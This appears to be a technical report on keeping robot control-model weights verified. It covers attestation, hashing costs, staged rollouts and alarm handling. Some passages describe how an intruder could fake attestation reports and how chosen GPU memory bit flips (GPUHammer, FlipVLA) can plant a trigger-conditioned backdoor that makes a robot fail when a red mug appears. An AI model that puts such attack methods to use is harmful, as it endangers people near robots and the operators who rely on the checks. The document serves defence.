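Without hardware support, the report in step 9 is just a message from the robot's software. Suppose an intruder has full control of robot 17 and has loaded harmful weights. The intruder can change the reporting program so that it always sends the approved hash. If the program signs its reports with a key stored on the disk, the intruder can use that key too, and the server receives the approved hash with a valid signature.

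Adding a random number to the check doesn't help much. The server could ask for the hash of that number joined to the whole weights file, which nobody could work out in advance, but the intruder can keep the genuine weights on the spare partition and calculate the answer from those. A correct answer would show only that the approved file is somewhere on the robot, and the harmful file could still be controlling the arm.

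An attacker could realistically take full control of a robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes flaws that could give a nearby attacker full control of the computer that moves Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid.

A hardware-signed report is much harder to fake because the intruder can't get the signing key or erase what is already in the register. If the intruder changed the startup software, the report shows the change. The loader can also cover the weights by adding the manifest hash to the register before it runs the model.

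However, measured boot records only what started, so it doesn't detect an intruder who breaks into a program that is already running. If that happens before the robot loads its weights, the intruder can add the approved manifest hash to the register and then load different weights. The server would then receive a false record with a genuine hardware signature.

Regular restarts help because the robot comes back with approved software and weights, unless the intruder has found a way to survive a restart. The company could have every robot restart on its dock each night and withhold the next day's work until the server has accepted a new attestation. An intruder could still break in again by exploiting the same flaw each morning, so the company also has to fix the flaw.

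### Changes to the weights after loading

dm-verity and fs-verity check data when it comes off the disk. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, a single altered bit can matter a great deal. In a common 2-byte format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent (the part of the number that sets its scale) can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655. Flipping the lowest bit of the same weight changes it by less than 0.1%.

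Some of these changes are accidents. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing hardware as causes, and notes that running chips at a lower voltage makes errors more likely. In a language model, one error can affect every word that follows. An error in a control model can carry forward in a similar way, because each movement changes what the camera captures next.

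Some bit flips are deliberate. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads parts of the memory so often that bits change in neighbouring parts it has no permission to write to. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight bits they could flip, but one flip in a damaging position reduced the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from about 71% to under 1%. Flips in less important positions had almost no effect.

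At the time, error-correcting memory was an effective defence. It stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, it slowed AI programs by 3–10%. Many systems leave it off, and *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with it off by default. This matters to robot makers who run the control model on a rented server.

By September 2026, error correction was no longer enough to stop bit-flip attacks on GPU memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) could crash an A6000 about once an hour with error correction on, and could also take full control of the computer. With it off, they produced about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of workstation card, compared with 16 in the 2025 study.

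These attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU, and none of the studies tested a robot. Many robots use compact boards, such as the NVIDIA Jetson Orin in hadiaali's fleet, that have a different type of memory. This memory is not necessarily safe, since earlier researchers had attacked a related type in phones. On a robot that runs only the company's own software, an attacker would first have to break in, and could then probably do harm more easily in other ways. The risk is greater on a shared server, where the attacker could be another customer. A company that rents a whole GPU avoids sharing its memory with strangers.

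### What bit flips do to a robot

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how flipping bits in the weights affects control models. In simulation, a version of OpenVLA with 8-bit weights completed 88% of one set of tasks. After three chosen flips, it failed all 50 attempts, while 300 random flips did little harm. Models that build up each movement in several small steps were more resistant, needing 100 to 300 chosen flips.

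Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They changed the weights in software, by amounts equivalent to 100 bit flips, instead of attacking the memory. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original weights, 16 of 20 with random changes and none of 20 with chosen changes.

The result for random flips is less reassuring for the example company, which stores each weight in 2 bytes. In that format, ten or more random flips made a related model produce invalid numbers. The motor controller should reject these and stop the arm, so the fault would at least be obvious.

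Flips that take effect only in certain situations would be worse. Gao and colleagues tried to make a model fail only when a particular pattern appeared, but their changes ruined its normal behaviour too. Three months later, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in simulation with 68 flips. The attack worked 90–100% of the time when a chosen object was in view and lowered the model's success rate in ordinary scenes by at most 1.5 percentage points. In one test the object was a red mug. Green and blue mugs had little effect, but an orange one sometimes caused failures.

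Zhao and colleagues assumed that an attacker could flip exactly the bits they chose, and didn't test the attack on real memory. But their result shows that a robot could pass the motion self-test in step 8 every morning and still fail whenever someone put down a red mug.

Hashing the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals would detect the change. With a check every ten minutes, a harmful change would go unnoticed for five minutes on average, long enough for a robot running five control steps per second to make 1,500 movements. When the hashes differ, the robot should stop the arm, reload the weights from the verified partition and report the event. A single incident may well be a random error, but several on one robot suggest failing memory or an attack.

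Protecting only the most important weights uses fewer resources but is less dependable. Gao and colleagues found that guarding 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights kept its success rate at 60% after 100 targeted bit flips in the other weights. The same approach failed on a model of the tougher kind, even when it protected 14% of the weights in the part that generates movements. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) proposes a method for detecting and correcting errors in any of a network's weights while the network runs. The method is intended for robots in places such as Mars or radioactive sites.

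### Releasing to 20, then 200, then 2,000 robots

A robot can pass every check above and still run a bad model if the approved model is faulty. Uptane recommends trying a release on reserved vehicles first, but a few test machines can't represent 2,000 robots at different customers' sites. The example company can then roll out the update in stages, with 20 robots for a day, 200 for two days, and then all 2,000.

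Suppose a fault appears at random at a certain average rate, the robots work around the clock, and the company notices it every time. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

| How often the fault occurs | 20 robots for 24 hours | 200 robots for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| once in 100 hours | 99% | almost certain |
| once in 1,000 hours | 38% | almost certain |
| once in 10,000 hours | 5% | 62% |
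| once in 100,000 hours | 0.5% | 9% |

The two stages catch common faults well but often miss rare ones. Together they provide 10,080 hours of operation. If a fault doesn't appear in that time, the company can be 95% confident only that it occurs less than about once in 3,400 hours. At that rate, the full fleet would still have about 14 faults a day. For anything that could injure someone, the company has to rely on its earlier tests and the separate safety controller.

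The company should deliberately include every type of board, camera and arm in the first group it updates, along with old machines and robots in dark warehouses or at sites with poor connections. A random group can easily miss rare hardware. If 20 robots in the fleet have cameras from a slightly different production batch, a random group of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a random group of 200 has about an 88% chance. The company can still choose at random within each category, so that an attacker can't predict which robots will go first.

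The company should also decide in advance what will stop the rollout. One reasonable rule is to compare emergency stops, dropped objects and human interventions per 1,000 hours with those of robots still running the old release at similar sites. If the new release is clearly worse, the director stops offering it and sends the affected robots back to the old one. So that robots can go back, the company shouldn't raise the release counter until the last stage is over, unless the old release is dangerous.

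If some of the 200 robots are still running the old weights because the installation failed, their good results would make the new model look safer than it is. For the comparison, the server should therefore count only the hours when a robot's attestation showed the new manifest hash.

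## What hash verification costs for large models

With the checks described so far, each robot hashes its 14 GB of weights when it installs a release, each time it starts, and possibly every few minutes while it works. One pass takes about 13 seconds on a single core of a small robot computer. This computing time costs little compared with paying the staff who approve releases and respond to alarms.

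### How long one pass takes

To hash a file, a computer has to read it from storage and run the hash function over it. If it finishes reading before it starts hashing, a file of size S takes

S / B_read + S / B_hash

where B_read is the speed of the drive and B_hash is the speed at which one processor core can hash. Suppose the robot's drive delivers 3 GB per second and a core hashes 1.1 GB per second. Reading 14 GB takes 4.7 seconds and hashing it takes 12.7, or 17.4 seconds in all.

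Most software hashes one piece while the drive fetches the next, so the slower operation sets the pace. If k cores share the hashing, the time is about

max(S / B_read, S / (k × B_hash))

Hashing the weights takes 12.7 seconds on one core. Three cores could cut that to 4.2 seconds, but reading the weights from the drive still takes 4.7 seconds, so a fourth core wouldn't help.

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step needs the result of the one before, so hashing a single file can use only one core. In a Merkle tree, each chunk of the file has its own hash, so several cores can hash different chunks at the same time.

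Sigstore's documentation for an early version of its model-signing tool shows both effects. The test model was Falcon-7B, a language model that is also 14 GB. On a server with 48 virtual processors, verification took 11.8 seconds with the files whole and 1.8 seconds with them split into 1 GB pieces. On a machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, it took about two minutes either way. The drive was probably the bottleneck there, since the second processor should have helped if hashing had been the slow part. Each figure comes from a single run.

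### Hash speeds on Arm processors

Most robot computers use Arm processors, many of which have special instructions for SHA-256. wolfSSL, a company that sells cryptographic software, measured the effect of these instructions using NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small board used in robots. The board has too little memory for a 14 GB model, but larger Orin boards use the same type of core.

Vardanian's *AWS Graviton checksums on NEON vs SVE* reports tests of three generations of Amazon's Arm server processors. Texas Instruments (2022, 2024) gives figures for small industrial chips of the kind that might run a robot's speed and force controller.

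| Processor | Hash function | Speed | Time for 14 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, 1 core | SHA-256, special instructions | 1.10 GB/s | 13 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 1 core | SHA-256, ordinary C code | 0.15 GB/s | 96 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 1 core | SHA-512 | 0.32 GB/s | 44 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 1 core | SHA3-256 | 0.26 GB/s | 53 s |
| Amazon Graviton4 | SHA-256, optimised assembly code | 1.75 GB/s | 8 s |
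| Amazon Graviton4 | SHA-256, ordinary Rust code | 0.37 GB/s | 38 s |
| TI AM64x, 2 cores | SHA-256 | 0.86 GB/s | 16 s |
| TI AM62P, 4 cores | SHA-256 | 2.22 GB/s | 6 s |

Software affects hashing time more than the chip does. On the same Orin Nano core, ordinary C code takes over seven times as long as code that uses the special instructions. A robot maker whose check takes a minute and a half should look at its cryptographic library before buying a faster board.

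SHA-3 is a newer standard than SHA-256, with a different internal design, and the Orin Nano has no instructions for it. It is also slower than SHA-256 on some desktop processors. In *amd64 alder2,big*, from bench.cr.yp.to's public cryptographic benchmarks, an Intel core needs about 6.1 cycles per byte for SHA3-256 and 2.1 for SHA-256.

BLAKE3 is a recent tree-structured hash function designed for speed. On one AMD processor, bench.cr.yp.to's *amd64 cezanne* lists it at 0.78 cycles per byte, compared with 2.02 for SHA-256. The gap is smaller on an older AMD chip, where bench.cr.yp.to's *amd64 rome0* lists BLAKE3 at 1.66 and SHA-256 at 2.02.

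BLAKE3's speed advantage over SHA-256 can disappear on Arm. A user with an Apple M2 Max laptop told the BLAKE3 project that it was 1.3 times slower than SHA-256 on one core, and later measured a gap of 12–13%. People replying on the project's page attributed this to Apple's fast SHA-256 instructions and Arm's narrow vector registers, which hold 128 bits, compared with 512 on some Intel chips. If the same ratios held on the Orin Nano, BLAKE3 would take 14 to 16 seconds to hash 14 GB. Using several cores would speed up both BLAKE3 and a Merkle tree of SHA-256 hashes.

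SHA-256 is therefore the sensible default for a robot. Engineers who time hash functions on a server could easily choose SHA-512 wrongly, because server processors with SHA-512 instructions run it faster than SHA-256, according to wolfSSL.

A badly written reading loop can also take longer than the hashing. Vardanian hashed a file in Python by reading 4,096 bytes at a time, which took 12.6 seconds. Mapping the file into memory cut this to 4.1 seconds, even though the hashing code was slower. Mapping control weights brings back the gap between check and use, so it is better to read them into memory in large pieces and hash them there. Sigstore changed its tool's default chunk size to 1 MB shortly before version 1.0.

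### From 14 GB to 1 TB

Both terms in the formula are proportional to file size. The hashing speeds in the table are for the Orin Nano using special CPU instructions for SHA-256, and the drive speeds are typical for each type of drive. The six-core row is calculated as if the work divided perfectly among the cores.

| Operation | 14 GB | 140 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from built-in flash memory (eMMC), 0.3 GB/s | 47 s | 8 min | 56 min |
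| Read from a SATA solid-state drive, 0.55 GB/s | 25 s | 4 min | 30 min |
| Read from an NVMe solid-state drive, 3 GB/s | 5 s | 47 s | 6 min |
| SHA3-256, one core | 53 s | 9 min | 63 min |
| SHA-256, one core | 13 s | 2 min | 15 min |
| SHA-256, six cores | 2 s | 21 s | 2.5 min |

When the robot overlaps reading and hashing, the total time is roughly the longer of the two. A robot with eMMC storage needs 47 seconds to load its weights whether it checks them or not, because a single core can easily hash the data as fast as the storage delivers it. Hashing adds a noticeable delay only with a fast drive, and splitting the work across three cores removes most of that delay.

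A 1 TB model would almost certainly run on a server, which has more cores and faster drives. The server still shouldn't hash the model as a single file, because one core would take about 15 minutes at this speed.

### Hashing on the GPU

Gan and Ghodsi of Purdue University built Sentry to hash weights after they reach GPU memory. Some servers use NVIDIA's GPUDirect to load weights straight from the drive to the GPU, and a check on the main processor would force the data off that direct path. Hashing on the GPU also checks the copy that the model will use.

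Sentry builds a Merkle tree in two stages:

1. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each GPU thread one block to hash.
2. The threads then combine the hashes in pairs up to the root, which Sentry compares with the value in a signed record.

The software usually scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, which makes them harder to hash. Sentry can copy them into one continuous area, hash each layer separately, or leave them in place and use a lookup table to find where each thread's block starts.

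Copying the model is simple but needs enough memory for a second copy. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, copying took 8,623 MB of extra memory, while hashing in place took 54 MB. At the same ratios, the example's control model would need an extra 14 GB for copying or about 88 MB for hashing in place. The processor and GPU share memory on many robot boards, so the extra 14 GB may not be available.

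Gan and Ghodsi tested five models, ranging from ResNet152, an image model with 60 million parameters, to GPT2-XL. They ran Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. For comparison, they ran Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD Threadripper. Hashing GPT2-XL on the AMD processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, while saving the model to disk took 34 seconds.

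Sentry's largest speedup, 269 times, came from hashing GPT2-XL in place with SHA-3. With SHA-256 on the same card, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times faster, depending on the model and how its layers were arranged. The AMD processor has instructions for SHA-256, so there was much less time to save. A robot maker that uses SHA-256 should expect a gain in this lower range.

Even the lower range overstates what the GPU contributes. The ordinary hashing ran in sequence, so it would have left most of the 64 cores idle. Some of Sentry's gain comes from splitting the hash, which a CPU can also do. Sigstore's tool became more than six times faster on its 48-processor server just by splitting the files.

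Gan and Ghodsi also ran the SHA-256 version on three data-centre GPUs. The fastest, an A100, hashed GPT2-XL 52 times as fast as the AMD processor. All four GPU types produced identical hashes. Unlike training, hashing uses only whole-number operations, so rounding can't cause differences.

None of these tests ran on a robot's computer, and the largest model had less than a quarter of the example's 7 billion parameters. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. Gan and Ghodsi used GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that passes data through main memory, so they didn't measure the full benefit of loading data directly into GPU memory.

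The formula suggests that GPU hashing would save the example robot very little time at startup. Reading the weights from the drive takes 4.7 seconds however fast the hashing is, and three Arm cores can already hash the data as fast as the drive supplies it. GPU hashing is more useful on a rented server with a separate graphics card, especially for repeated checks of weights already in the card's memory.

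Sentry hashes a model's layers in memory, which gives a different value from the SHA-256 hash of the file, so a company that adopts it has to list both hashes in the manifest. Sentry also copies the private key into GPU memory when it signs a model. The example company keeps its approvers' keys on offline hardware tokens, so it should compute the hash on the GPU but sign the manifest separately.

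### Choosing a chunk size

Smaller chunks let the robot detect an error sooner and fetch less data again, but they need a longer list of hashes. With 32-byte hashes, the costs for 14 GB are:

| Chunk size | Number of chunks | Size of hash list | Time to hash one chunk on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 | 32 bytes | 13 s |
| 1 GB | 14 | 448 bytes | 0.9 s |
| 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes) | 3,338 | 107 KB | 4 ms |
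| 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) | 213,624 | 6.8 MB | 0.06 ms |
| 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) | 3,417,969 | 109 MB | 0.004 ms |

Chunks of about 4 MB work well for downloads. The hash list is tiny, and a damaged chunk takes about a third of a second to fetch again over a 100 Mbit/s connection. Blocks of 4 KiB work better for checks during disk reads, as in dm-verity, because programs often read small parts of a file. The hashes for these blocks still add up to less than 1% of the model's size, and the robot doesn't have to download them. It can build the hash tree from the weights it received and compare the root with the signed one.

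Very small pieces also slow the hashing, because each piece adds a fixed overhead. On the AM64x, Texas Instruments measured 6,866 Mbit/s for pieces of 16,384 bytes, 5,812 for 1,024 bytes and only 559 for 16 bytes. At 4 KiB, the loss of speed should be less than 15%.

### Sending only the chunks that changed

If a new release differs from the old one in only a few places, the robot can compare the two lists of chunk hashes and download only the chunks that differ. Suppose engineers retrain a few layers that take up 5% of the file. About 175 of the 3,500 chunks change, so each robot downloads 700 MB instead of 14 GB, and the fleet downloads 1.4 TB instead of 28 TB. Hashing the new chunks takes 0.6 seconds, and updating the Merkle tree takes at most 12 more hashes per chunk.

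The saving can disappear if the changes are scattered. A 4 MB chunk holds 2 million weights, so if retraining alters one weight in a million at random, about 86% of the chunks contain at least one change. With 4 KiB blocks, only about 0.2% would contain a change, but the company would have to send the longer hash list to identify them. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly every weight slightly, so neither size makes the update smaller. A company that wants small updates has to freeze most of the layers during training or train only an adapter.

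After a partial download, the robot should hash the complete release before using it. The robot builds the release by copying unchanged chunks from the old partition, and a failing drive or an intruder could have altered those chunks since the last check. The extra 12 seconds of hashing is a small delay given that the partial download has already saved 13.3 GB.

### Lattice hashing

A Merkle tree handles replaced chunks well, but adding or removing chunks in the middle shifts every later chunk. Lattice hashing avoids this by adding the chunk hashes together. It treats each hash as a row of numbers, adds the rows column by column, and discards any overflow.

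A toy version has two numbers per row and keeps only the last digit of each sum. If three chunks hash to (3, 7), (5, 1) and (9, 4), the total is (7, 2). If the second chunk changes and its new hash is (6, 8), the company subtracts the old row and adds the new one:

(7 − 5 + 6, 2 − 1 + 8) = (8, 9)

Adding up all three rows again gives the same result. The work doesn't depend on the number of chunks, and removing a chunk takes only one subtraction.

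Adding the block hashes in a different order gives the same total, so an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing it. To prevent this, Gan and Ghodsi include each block's position in its hash when they apply the method to a model. Their GPU version of lattice hashing was 5 to 500 times as fast as their CPU version.

Sentry also uses this order-independent hashing for training data, because training software shuffles the examples. It keeps a running total for each data source and adds to it as batches arrive. After a full pass through the data, it can compare each total with the one the source signed. With batches of 32, checking took 13% of the data-loading time for a set of small images and 5% for a set of text. With hashing on the main processor, the figures were 41% and 76%. Raising the number of sources from 1 to 128 slowed checking by only about 15%, though the example fleet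 would have 2,000 sources.

Lattice hashing suits the example company's dataset, which gains new recordings every night and occasionally loses a bad one. It is less suitable for release weights. An attacker who can vary millions of blocks can choose from an enormous number of sums, so a lattice hash must be much longer than an ordinary hash to be equally secure.

Sentry's lattice hashes are 64 bytes long. For a 14 GB file in 8 KB blocks, a generalised birthday attack would take about 2^45 hash computations by the usual estimate, which is feasible, unlike the 2^256 needed for SHA-256. Facebook's Folly library, whose implementation Gan and Ghodsi follow, uses lattice hashes of at least 2,048 bytes, and a company that adopts the method should do the same.

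### What the rest of the system costs

To compare hashing with the other costs, suppose the example company publishes one release a month for one type of board. The comparison uses invented prices of $60 per hour of staff time, $10 per hour of lost robot work, $0.08 per GB sent and $0.15 per kWh of electricity.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount | Extra cost of verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
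| Downloads | 12 × 28 TB | $27,000 | no |
| Parking robots to switch models | 5 minutes per robot per release | $20,000 | no |
| Testing | 33 staff hours per release | $24,000 | no |
| Hashing while parked | 13 seconds per robot per release | $850 | yes |
| Electricity for hashing | 25 watts, at each release and one start a day | $10 | yes |
| Approvals and key ceremonies | 60 staff hours | $3,600 | yes |
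| On-call cover for the log monitor | $5 an hour, day and night | $44,000 | yes, unless someone is already on call |
| Investigating alarms | 100 alarms, 2 hours each | $12,000 | yes |

Verification adds about $60,000 a year in costs, nearly 99% of it for staff time. If the company already has someone on call for robot faults, the added cost falls to about $16,000, of which staff time is still 95%. The table excludes the cost of building the system, which for a small company may be more than the cost of running it for several years.

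Checking signatures adds almost no time. wolfSSL measured 7,020 verifications a second for ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum signature scheme, on one Orin Nano core, so a robot could check 13 signatures in about 2 milliseconds. The board's security chip function is slow because each request must cross into an isolated part of the processor, so it should sign only the short attestation report, and the main cores should do the bulk hashing.

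At 100 Mbit/s, one robot needs about 19 minutes to download 14 GB of weights. If 20 robots share that connection, they need more than six hours, which could slow down everything else that uses it. A small server at each site can instead download the weights once and let the robots copy them locally. With 100 such sites, this cuts internet traffic from 28 TB to 1.4 TB per release. Hash checks make this safer because the robots don't have to trust the local server to send the right bytes. The checks can therefore save more download time than they add in computing time.

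**Hardware variants.** If each of the 2,000 trials in the example's test report takes one minute, testing one variant takes 33 hours. With three types of board and two levels of precision, the company has six variants and six manifests. Testing then costs $144,000 a year, far more than anything else in the table. Most of that cost comes from supporting different hardware rather than from verification, but the company can't skip the tests if it strictly forbids running untested files. Standardising on one board would save more than any improvement in hashing.

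**Approvals.** The 60 hours cover two hours per release for each of two approvers, plus a yearly key ceremony in which three root key holders spend half a day signing a new root file. Sigstore's library is designed to let a training program sign a model automatically when saving it, which suits the training records. The company shouldn't automate the final approval, because its purpose is to make someone look at the test results.

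A hash mismatch always means some bits are wrong, but the cause is usually harmless, such as a worn drive or a random memory error. If each robot has one such error in its loaded weights every 20 years, a fleet of 2,000 robots has 100 a year. If an attacker strikes once in ten years, staff will investigate about 1,000 harmless alarms for each real one, and may well stop taking alarms seriously before the real one comes.

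The robots can handle most of these alarms themselves. A robot that finds a mismatch stops its arm, reloads the weights and checks them again, and the server records the event without alerting anyone. The server should alert a person if the same robot fails the check repeatedly, or if two robots report the same wrong hash. Random errors would almost never produce the same wrong hash twice, so a repeated one points to a bad release or a deliberate change. An attacker could avoid matching hashes by giving each robot a slightly different file, so staff should still review isolated mismatches during working hours.

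A mistake in the manifest can produce many alarms at once. If an engineer forgets to list a new configuration file, every robot offered the release rejects it. A staged rollout reduces the number of rejections from, say, 2,000 to 20.

### How often to check again

Spoczynski and colleagues, who built the Atlas system for recording training, found that repeated checks took almost constant time if the software kept track of which components had already passed. They warn that continuous hardware attestation of every component adds significant overhead, and suggest full verification at critical stages with lighter checks in between.

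A robot needs more caution about remembered results. A note that the weights passed yesterday says nothing about a file that someone replaced this morning, so the robot should hash the weights again at each start unless something like dm-verity checks every block as the robot reads it. The cost of each schedule for one robot is:

| Schedule | Hashing time | Share of one core |
|---|---|---|
| At each monthly update | 13 seconds a month, per pass | almost 0% |
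| At each daily start | 13 seconds a day | 0.01% |
| Every ten minutes, in memory | 30 minutes a day | 2% |
| Continuously, in memory | 24 hours a day | 100% |

Hashing the weights at every update and every start takes little of a robot's working time. Installation hashes the weights up to three times, but the robot is parked only during the pass at loading. Robots that restart on their docks overnight lose no working time to the daily check.

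A check every ten minutes is also practical on boards where the CPU and GPU share memory, because an ordinary CPU core can then read the loaded weights. The check should run at low priority, since a burst of hashing that delays a control step could do more harm than the rare error it is meant to catch. The company should run its normal tests with the check switched on. It also has to record the hash of the weights as they are laid out in memory, as with Sentry.

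Continuous checking would find a changed chunk after about six seconds on average instead of five minutes. It would take up a whole core, which at about 4 watts per core and the assumed electricity price would add roughly $11,000 a year to the fleet's bill. An arm can still make about 30 movements in six seconds, so the separate speed and force controller remains necessary. The extra cost is hard to justify for most robots. It might make sense for a robot that works close to people and has a core to spare, or for a rented server where other customers' programs share the GPU.

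These schedules don't work for much larger models on a single core. One core at the Orin Nano's speed would take 15 minutes to hash 1 TB of weights, so it couldn't check them every ten minutes. A server could keep to that schedule with two cores, each busy about three-quarters of the time, or with a GPU method like Sentry, which nobody has yet tested at that size.
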